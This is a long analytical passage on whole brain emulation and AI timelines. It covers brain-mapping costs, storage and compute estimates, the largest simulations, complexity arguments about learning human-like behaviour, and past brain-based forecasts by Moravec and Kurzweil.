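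The $100 million figure is therefore a projection for a method that does not yet work. PATHFINDER achieved its 84-fold gain on high-quality electron microscope images, and the gain may be smaller with expanded tissue. E11 Bio tested its barcodes on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, about one part in 50,000 of a mouse brain. Getting the barcodes into every neuron is also difficult, because one of the better viruses for delivering genes through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. Still, the 2023 estimate's assumption that people would do nearly all the proofreading already looks out of date.

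### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. If costs rose in proportion to volume, a method that mapped a mouse brain for $100 million would map a human brain for about $240 billion. Finishing the human map within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working at their present speed. Zanichelli and colleagues liken the required facilities to modern semiconductor plants.

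Larger brains are harder to cut into smooth slabs, and more of their axons cross from one slab to another. Barcodes would help with this, but neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need to receive the virus before death. With 25 proteins there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible barcodes, so in a brain of 80 billion neurons, about 2,400 would share each one. Most of these would be far enough apart to distinguish by position. By one estimate, about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, which is a low error rate by the standards of current maps.

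The pictures would take up an enormous amount of storage. At a resolution of 10 nm, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. With two bytes for each voxel, a human brain needs

1.2 × 10⁶ mm³ × 10¹⁵ voxels × 2 bytes = 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes

or 2.4 zettabytes. The range for brains of different sizes is 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. One estimate put all the digital storage in the world in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes, so a single brain would fill around a seventh of it.

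One compression method shrinks electron microscope pictures by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). That is still more than most data centres hold, but enough money would buy the storage. The finished map would be far smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, which comes to 8 petabytes, or 0.008 exabytes. But researchers could not safely delete the pictures until they knew which details an emulation needs.

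### Recording a living brain

As with the lobster and fly circuits, a map of the synapses leaves out many of the values that determine how neurons respond. Modellers use recordings of living neurons to estimate these values and check the resulting model.

The ideal recording would capture every spike from every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues set a slightly lower standard, which was to record at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once with each spike visible. They found that no one had met it in any species. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. Both used calcium imaging, which is usually too slow to show single spikes.

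| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Measurements per second | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging | Up to about a million, in mouse cortex | Often 1–30 | Blurs spikes together and can't see deep into tissue |
| Voltage imaging | Hundreds in mice, approaching tens of thousands in zebrafish | Hundreds | Signals are faint and recordings are short |
| Electrodes | Hundreds to a few thousand | 10,000 or more | Pick up only the neurons beside them |
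| Functional MRI | The whole human brain, but no individual neurons | Less than one | Follows blood oxygen, which changes over about ten seconds |

Calcium imaging, which Randi and colleagues used in worms, relies on a protein that glows when a neuron is active. A common version takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and 150 to lose half of it, so several quick spikes merge into one glow. Newer versions are faster, but then the microscope limits the recording speed because it has to scan the brain layer by layer. It can scan nearly all of a young zebrafish's neurons only one to four times a second.

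Other proteins respond directly to voltage, within milliseconds. But they have to sit in the cell's thin membrane, and their brightness changes by only 2–50% when the voltage changes by 100 mV, whereas calcium sensors can change by more than 1,000%. Detecting such a faint signal takes bright light, which damages the cells, so most recordings last only minutes.

Better proteins and microscopes may solve these problems in small, transparent animals. Large brains also present a physical obstacle because their tissue scatters light. The best microscopes can image individual neurons only to a depth of 1 to 1.3 millimetres, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Scanning more neurons with a laser leaves less time for each, which makes the signals noisier, and raising the laser's power to compensate heats the tissue. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once near the surface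 of a mouse's brain, or about 1.4% of the total, but they could measure each one only twice a second. These methods also require genetically altered neurons, so researchers can't currently use them in people.

Electrodes are fast enough but reach very few cells. In patients undergoing brain surgery, one thin probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time. Recording all of the brain's 86 billion neurons this way would take about 860 million probes, which would destroy the brain. Functional MRI needs no surgery, but even at high resolution each measurement averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons.

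Mapping avoids the limits on recording a living brain because the tissue is dead. Researchers can slice it, swell it, and spend years photographing it with many microscopes in parallel. To record a living brain, they have to capture activity everywhere at once, through intact tissue, in milliseconds and without harming it. Ultrasound travels through tissue better than light does and might one day reach every neuron in a mouse, but it currently can't pick out single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible.

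Emulation may still be possible, but builders would have to infer how most human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Some evidence suggests that they could. In slices of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. In the student and teacher networks that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied, recordings from a small share of the neurons were enough to predict the rest. Researchers could learn the rules linking structure to activity in worms, flies and fish, where they can measure both in the same animal, and then apply those rules to human tissue. But human neurons may follow different rules, and without full recordings it would be hard to find where the model had gone wrong.

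### How much arithmetic a brain needs

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a human brain would need at each of their levels of detail by multiplying three numbers:

FLOP/s = things to update × operations per update × updates per second

The last column of the table below is for an exascale computer, which performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second. JUPITER, at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, is one.

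| Level | Things to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory | Time to compute one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking network | 10¹⁵ synapses | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁹ | 8 petabytes | 10 seconds |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10 petabytes | Nearly 3 hours |
| 6: metabolome | 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes | About 4 months |

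For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom's table gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a tenth of the product of their factors. Their total would be right for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, the commonly quoted 100 trillion. For level 5, they list 10¹⁶ quantities to update, ten in each compartment, but their total of 10²² is correct only if one counts compartments instead of quantities. The level 6 figures multiply correctly. These errors make little difference, since they call the numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and each of these levels needs about a thousand times as much computation as the one before.

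The amount of detail required matters far more than the exact speed of the computer. At level 4, an exascale machine would run a brain at a tenth of its natural speed. At level 5, simulating one day would take it 27 years. If every molecule mattered, as at level 10, the simulation would need an estimated 10⁴³ FLOP/s, and an exascale machine would take more than 20 million times the age of the universe to simulate one second of brain activity. Without scale separation somewhere well above single molecules, whole brain emulation is hopeless in practice.

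More recent estimates are much lower. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, depending on whether the model treats it as a point or divides it into five compartments. For 86 billion neurons, that gives

0.3 million × 86 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

4 million × 86 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

An exascale computer could in theory do either amount of arithmetic in real time. The older level 5 estimate is nearly 30,000 times the higher figure, mostly because it assumes much more detailed neurons. It divides 10¹⁵ compartments among 10¹¹ neurons, which gives each neuron 10,000 compartments instead of five. No one knows which estimate is closer to what an emulation needs.

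The computing power needed to simulate point neurons depends heavily on how often the computer updates each synapse. The level 4 estimate assumes 1,000 updates a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Human cortical neurons at rest often fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives makes far fewer updates. At one spike a second, with 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 operations per update, such a program would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the level 4 figure and close to the lower of the recent estimates.

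But the recent estimates leave out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses. Scaling up from mice also assumes that a human neuron needs no more computation than a mouse neuron. And the estimates cover only running a finished model. Fitting the model's unknown values to data would take more computation, and there is no reliable estimate of how much.

Simulating a body and its surroundings, which Heylighen considers essential to intelligence, would add very little to the computation required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a body with realistic muscles needs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and that a convincing environment for all the senses needs several times that. Together they need less than 0.01% of the arithmetic for a level 4 brain.

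### Why memory is the tighter limit

A computer can do arithmetic only on data that has reached its processor. In a level 4 simulation, it has to fetch eight bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, do about ten operations, and store the result, all a thousand times a second. The processor finishes the ten operations quickly and then waits for more data.

This problem has grown worse as computers have improved. Over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years. Every two years, the rate at which chips read from memory has grown only 1.6-fold, and the rate at which they exchange data with one another 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

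Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In 2004 the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory. Today's El Capitan in the United States has 5.4 petabytes, about 540 times as much, but does arithmetic more than 42,000 times as fast. El Capitan still couldn't hold the 8 petabytes needed to simulate a human brain at level 4.

Even a mouse brain simulation needs more chips for memory than for computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one of the best current AI chips can supply. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, but the chip has only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation has to be spread over four to eight chips. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 chips.

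When a brain simulation is spread over thousands of chips, the chips have to exchange spikes constantly, because a neuron on one chip may connect to thousands of neurons on others. Most simulations advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, so to run in real time, the chips would have to finish a step and pass on its results about 10,000 times a second.

Engineers have designed chips for simulating neurons that keep memory beside the processor and work mainly when spikes arrive. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain. These chips suit simple model neurons better than detailed ones, whose voltages must be updated continuously even when no spikes arrive.

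### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have run networks that approach the size of a human brain or of a major part of it.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, on Japan's K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | About 80 |
| Whole human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | About 560 |
| Mouse cortex, on Japan's Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | About 2,600 |
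| Network the size of human cortex, on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | About 5,000 |

The Fudan team in China used about 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so at the slowest speed those five minutes took about ten hours. According to Asimov Press, the model had a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain.

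The Fugaku simulation had far fewer neurons but modelled each in more detail. SciTechDaily reports that it included the branches of each neuron and the electrical signals across its membranes, in 86 connected brain regions. The team, from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions, built it from databases of mouse cell types and connections. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, also a co-author of the 2025 report, said the simulation showed that much larger models are achievable. That is plausible, though a human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as this model. Fugaku already performs more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so simulating a human brain at the same level of detail would need either a far faster computer or much more time.

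Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that Jülich researchers showed the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network of spiking neurons as large as the human cortex. They were still preparing the brain simulation itself, which is meant to combine existing models of smaller regions. Their leader, Markus Diesmann, argues that size itself matters because large networks can do things that small ones can't.

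Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, thinks simulations the size of a brain may be possible, but says "simulations of the brain" are not. The existing models support this distinction. The Fudan team had no map of anyone's synapses, so they estimated the connections from MRI scans divided into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. The Fugaku team had better data, but no complete mouse connectome exists. Shuffling the connection strengths broke even the fly model's feeding circuit, so a network with the right number of neurons can't be expected to think if its connections are wrong.

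These runs do show that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human-sized network of simple neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect complete emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish within three to eight years, and probably of a human within a few decades. It suggested a human emulation would need an entire data centre. The forecast relies on the work of Arkhipov, Schons and their colleagues, who are optimistic about the field, and it assumes that someone will pay for the mapping.

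### Digital twins

Some researchers instead want to build a digital twin of the brain. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* summarises a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang, who defines a digital twin as a model of one person's brain that changes as new measurements of it come in. Doctors might use one to predict the course of a disease or try out a treatment.

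A digital twin is linked to a living person and can be useful without reproducing the causal processes inside the brain. An emulation has to reproduce those processes, but it doesn't need the link.

Zhang and her colleagues think a synapse-by-synapse map of a human brain is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible today. They propose instead to combine detailed maps of small pieces of tissue, statistics on cell and circuit types, and whole-brain MRI scans. They would judge a digital twin of the brain by how precise, complete and up to date its measurements are, not by how many neurons it contains.

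The Fudan simulation shows why the number of neurons can mislead. Its builders called it the Digital Twin Brain and based it on a scan of one of the researchers. After fitting, its activity across the cortex correlated at 0.75 with real MRI recordings. But each of those measurements averages a huge number of neurons, and many different patterns of firing would produce the same average. The match is evidence that the model captured large-scale activity in that person's brain, but it gives almost no information about whether any single neuron behaved correctly.

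Stanford University's project plans to train an AI model on recordings of brain activity rather than model individual neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person. The recordings will come from MRI and from magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical activity produces outside the head. Private donors are paying for the work, and The Transmitter notes doubts about how useful and feasible it is.

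If the Stanford model succeeds, it might predict how a person's brain will respond to a film or sentence the person has never encountered. But it would be a simulation, not an emulation. Like the language model trained on a diary, it could produce only guesses about anything its recordings didn't capture, including most of what the person remembers.

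## Whether "possible" implies "a matter of time"

Nobody can yet map a whole human brain, and researchers may never be able to record one completely. Many people still call human-level AI "a matter of time" because the brain is a physical system and they expect people to eventually build whatever physics allows. This reasoning conflates three different conclusions.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
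|---|---|
| Human-level AI is possible | Some artificial system could do what a human brain does |
| It will come eventually | A machine of realistic size and cost could do it, people keep working until they find out how, and no defeater stops them for good |
| It will come soon | All of the above, and research moves fast enough to finish by a stated date |

Something possible may never happen, even given unlimited time, because researchers may stop trying or their chances may get worse. If they never stopped trying and had a constant 1% chance of succeeding each year, their chance of succeeding within n years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after a century and more than 99.99% after a thousand years. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every decade, because easy ideas or money run out, the total chance of success never rises above about 18%.

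To predict that AI will arrive soon rather than eventually, one also needs to know how much work is left and how fast it is going. People often judge the speed of AI research by scores on standard tests. Landgrebe and Smith object that prominent tests are unreliable because some questions leak into the training data, some tests are badly made, and developers aim for high scores. These are good reasons to distrust a particular score, but they don't show that the abilities the tests are meant to measure have stopped improving.

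### Why the emulation argument gives no date

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI "before long", by which he means within centuries. That timing comes from only one of his premises, that people will be able to emulate a brain before long. His other premises, such as that the brain is a machine, have no dates in them. If the premise about emulation said "within ten thousand years" instead, the argument would be just as valid, and its conclusion would be that AI will come within ten thousand years.

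Chalmers told his critics that he was counting on a span of centuries to make his premises more plausible. Predicting a shorter span requires separate evidence about scanning, modelling and computing, and any doubt about that evidence is also a reason to doubt the predicted date.

### An upper bound

The emulation argument is more useful as a limit on how late AI could come. If emulation would work by some date and someone carries it out, human-level AI exists by then at the latest, because the emulation itself counts. It exists earlier if an easier method works first. For any year t, therefore,

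P(human-level AI by t) ≥ P(human emulation by t)

In the 2024 survey of neuroscientists, for example, the median respondent was 50% confident that someone would emulate a human by 2125. If that estimate is right, the chance of human-level AI by 2125 is at least 50%. The estimate covers only emulation, so 2125 is not a forecast of when AI will arrive. Chalmers listed three other ways to build it: writing the program directly, machine learning, and artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the best ones survive. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the other two.

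Emulation suits this use because its goal is well defined, which Sandberg and Bostrom saw as its advantage. One can count the neurons that researchers have mapped and work out the cost of mapping the rest.

The time needed for emulation sets only an upper limit on how long human-level AI will take. If emulation needs another five hundred years, human-level AI could still arrive next year by another method. The limit also depends on people doing the work, so a technology that would succeed with a trillion dollars of funding sets no limit if nobody spends the money.

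### An illustrative calculation

Sandberg and Bostrom's list of assumptions, from computability to brain-centredness, has six items. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each and treats them as independent. The chance that all six are true is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

So a person can find every step very likely and still give the whole argument little better than even odds.

But the assumptions are probably not independent. If the brain had no scale separation above the level of molecules, scientists would also struggle to model its parts, and no real computer could run the resulting model. Assumptions that tend to fail together also tend to hold together, which raises the chance that all six are true. Suppose a single problem has a 5% chance of defeating all six, and the assumptions are otherwise independent. For each assumption to have a 90% chance of holding overall, it must have a 94.7% chance when that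 problem is absent. The chance that all six hold is then 0.95 × 0.947⁶ ≈ 69%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 90%.

Other routes to AI raise the figure further. If another method has a 50% chance of working, independently of whether emulation works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77.

| Supposition | Chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Emulation only, six independent assumptions at 80% each | 26% |
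| The same, at 90% each | 53% |
| The same, at 95% each | 74% |
| 90% each, with a 5% chance of one problem that defeats all six | 69% |
| 90% each, all holding or failing together | 90% |
| Six independent assumptions at 90%, plus another route with a 50% chance | 77% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a defeater that stops both routes | 69% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the probability of any of the assumptions, and small changes in those probabilities change the answer a lot. The answer also depends on how the argument is divided. Splitting each assumption into two and giving all twelve a 90% chance would lower 53% to 28%, although nothing about the brain would have changed. The figures also don't include a date. Adding one would require estimating the chance that each assumption holds and that the engineering is finished by a particular year.

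### Evolution and the existence proof

Chalmers also argues for the same conclusion without relying on copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or any intelligence of its own. People can plan, so they should be able to produce human-level AI too, and much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success suggests that intelligence isn't extremely hard to design, so engineers will probably find a way. This version relies on optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence. In the second, engineers run an evolutionary process on a computer until it produces intelligence, which requires enough computing power to match the part of natural selection that mattered for intelligence.

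That is a very large amount. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, around 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they allow ten times as many to cover all other animals. A very simple model neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore need

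10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations a second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

An exascale computer would take 10¹⁹ years to simulate the evolution of nervous systems, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that computers get ten times faster every 6.7 years. After a century at that rate, the best computers would still be about 10,000 times too slow to finish the simulation in a year. Simulating neurons in more detail would raise the requirement to as much as 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

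Engineers could avoid much of this work. Natural selection had to produce the chemistry that powers cells, and much of the selection pressure came from contests between parasites and immune systems. It also wasn't directed toward intelligence. A programmer can supply electricity and select for problem-solving alone. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, so the calculation can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

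Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, its success here is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

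How weak this evidence is depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. A hypothesis on which intelligence is easy to evolve and arises on a million planets would gain a million-to-one advantage over a hypothesis on which it is hard to evolve and arises on one planet. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to settling a biological question with so little biological evidence.

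Animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption. Octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from ours, and people would have been here to ask the question even if octopuses had never become intelligent. Octopus intelligence is therefore evidence that some kinds of intelligence evolve fairly easily, but the last step, from animal to human intelligence, may still have taken extraordinary luck. Because of these problems, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

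None of this undermines a simpler claim, that a physical object of little more than a litre can do everything human intelligence involves, because human brains already do it. This would be true even if evolution needed a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident to produce them. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible before people managed it.

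Knowing that something is possible is also little help in predicting when it will be built. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. And a brain proves only that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent. To conclude that a digital computer can be, one still has to answer Penrose's argument that human understanding is not computable.

### If emulation fails

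The evolutionary argument and the existence proof don't require AI to copy a brain, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings as birds do. So if emulation fails, what that means for AI depends on why it fails.

| Why emulation fails | What follows for other kinds of AI |
|---|---|
| The brain does something no computer can reproduce | Ordinary computers may never match people at everything, though other machines might |
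| Behaviour depends on details too fine to simulate | Little, unless every intelligent system needs such details |
| Researchers can't collect enough data from human brains | Nothing directly |
| Nobody will pay for it | Nothing directly |

On present evidence, the most likely obstacle to emulation is missing data, because living brains are so hard to record. An emulation requires data on how strongly each neuron affects the next. A program can learn to translate or prove theorems without this data, as long as it has examples and a measure of how well it has done. Showing that emulation is centuries away would therefore remove one upper bound on the date of AI, but it wouldn't show that AI is centuries away.

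### Going beyond human level

Even a successful emulation would not necessarily lead to anything more intelligent than a person. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproduction doesn't produce geniuses. Similarly, once an emulation behaves like the original person, making it more accurate only brings it closer to that person.

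Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more likely than brain simulation to be extendible. If a learning program reached human level, its developers could improve the learning method or run it for longer.

Chalmers expects emulation to help indirectly. Engineers could run emulated researchers on faster hardware. At a hundred times normal speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in under four days. He doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence, but a large group of fast researchers might find an extendible method sooner than ordinary people would. Researchers could also alter an emulated brain, or learn from it how thinking works. The upper bound therefore applies only to human-level AI. A latest date for superhuman AI must also include the time needed to find another method.

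### Whether a machine can learn to be like us

Some researchers accept that human-level AI is possible but argue that the most popular way of building it can't work in practice. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most developed argument of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and claim to prove that learning human-like thinking from data is intractable.

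A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Here the size, n, is the length of the description of a situation that a person might face. The time needed to solve an intractable problem can grow much faster. If it took 2ⁿ steps, for example, an exascale computer would need about a second for n = 60 and about 40,000 years for n = 100.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can sample error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A suitable program definitely exists, and Ingenia only has to find it. The standard for success is also very low. Suppose that in situation s, people might do anything in a set of behaviours B_s, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours.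 A program that chose at random would do something human-like with probability |B_s| / |B|. Ingenia's program A has to do only slightly better:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

The margin ε can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to produce such a program every time.

The theorem is that no tractable method can do this. The proof works by showing that such a method would also solve a problem that is already known to be intractable:

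1. In that problem, someone receives samples of inputs, each paired with the answer 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
2. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no tractable method can do this.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a tractable way of learning human behaviour. One could give it these samples instead, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on new samples.
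4. If the program did better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it didn't, there is almost certainly none.
5. This would solve the intractable problem, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They add that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without showing that a tractable way of finding it exists.

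Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof switches to a different problem between steps 2 and 3. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour. The samples in the intractable problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns unlike anything people do. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can learn to predict the output. Human behaviour has far more structure. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no tractable method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of the patterns that no tractable method can learn.

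Guerzhoy shows that something is wrong with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof then implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet programs learned to do it in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

One objection is that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, so human behaviour must include the hard patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that people really do this, and points out that a learner could see the intermediate steps on the paper, which might make the task much easier. Removing those steps would make the problem hard but artificial, like asking a program to predict coded messages without the secret key.

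A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system better at some patterns than others. The networks that succeeded with photographs had biases that suited images, so the proof would have to show that no biases suit human behaviour well enough.

Guerzhoy's reply refutes van Rooij and colleagues' claim to have proved that human-level AI is intractable, but he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. They are still right that "inevitable" is a strong word for something nobody knows how to find. Even if their theorem held, it would not rule out emulation, because Ingenia sees only what people do, whereas someone building an emulation can also examine the brain.

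Results like Hirahara's depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses evolution to question that assumption. He argues that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. But Shulman and Bostrom's selection effect could keep us from noticing how unlikely such an event was. Intractability also concerns how fast a problem's difficulty grows with its size, so one success on one planet can't show that the problem is tractable.

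### Bans and loss of interest

Even if human-level AI is possible and a practical method exists, something could still stop people from building it. Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents superhuman AI, it will most likely be a ban or a loss of interest rather than a disaster or a shortage, though he is far from sure that anything will.

It matters a great deal whether a defeater is permanent. A ban that lasts twenty years delays AI, and then the work can start again. A permanent one changes whether AI comes at all. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that human-level AI arrives and a 0.5% chance that something ends the research for good. The chance that AI comes first is

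2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80%

Without the permanent threat, the probability of eventual success would approach 100%. So even a small yearly risk makes "eventually" uncertain if it continues for as long as the research does.

A ban would have to cover every country and company able to do the work, and governments would have to keep enforcing it as computers became cheaper. When Chalmers discussed the possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent advanced AI, because this would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. That concern is a serious obstacle to a ban by one country. It is less serious for an agreement that rivals can check, since each would have some assurance that the others had stopped too. A ban might also cover only some methods. If governments forbade training large AI systems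 but still allowed laboratories to map brains for medicine, the route through emulation would remain partly open.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe how many early researchers who hoped to recreate human thinking on computers lost interest and moved on. Others later took up the work with different methods. Loss of interest would prevent AI permanently only if it spread to almost everyone with the means to continue, and lasted. That is hard to imagine while each improvement is useful or profitable in itself, but easier if progress stalls for a long time and the research produces nothing anyone wants to buy.

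Brain emulation is more likely than AI in general to be abandoned before it succeeds, because so few people work on it and much of the money has to be spent before there is anything to run. If another kind of AI reached human level first, the people funding emulation might well stop. That would end the emulation project without preventing human-level AI.

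## What brain-based forecasts of AI predicted, and how AI arrived

Since the 1970s, people have used the brain to predict when AI would arrive. Some predicted when researchers would simulate a brain. Others assumed that AI would arrive once computers were about as powerful as a brain, whether or not anyone had simulated one. Many of the predicted dates have passed.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's computer was too slow for even simple vision. Most AI researchers didn't think speed was the problem. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

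Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

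Moravec estimated how much computing power efficient programs would need to do the same job as large groups of neurons, not how much a brain simulation would need. Divided among 100 billion neurons, his figure allows each one 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

His figures and dates changed over the years, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

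| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | When a computer would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | In about 20 years, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

The forecasts of computer prices were good. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 did about 10¹⁴ operations a second (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). In the mid-1980s, Moravec had expected that money to buy a tenth of that speed by 2020.

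By 2004, several supercomputers had passed the brain's estimated speed of 10¹³ operations a second, but none of them was intelligent. Moravec had written in 1998 that AI research would have to wait for cheap computers, because nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He also expected large computers to "process large training sets" and the results to be copied into many smaller machines, which is close to how companies now build and distribute AI.

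### Kurzweil's two routes

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing power around 2023.

At 2020 prices, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ operations a second, roughly 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil had forecast. He thought computing power per dollar was doubling every year, but even three more years at that rate would have left it 250 times short. He had also assumed that neural network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, but the chip behind the 2020 figure was already designed for that kind of work.

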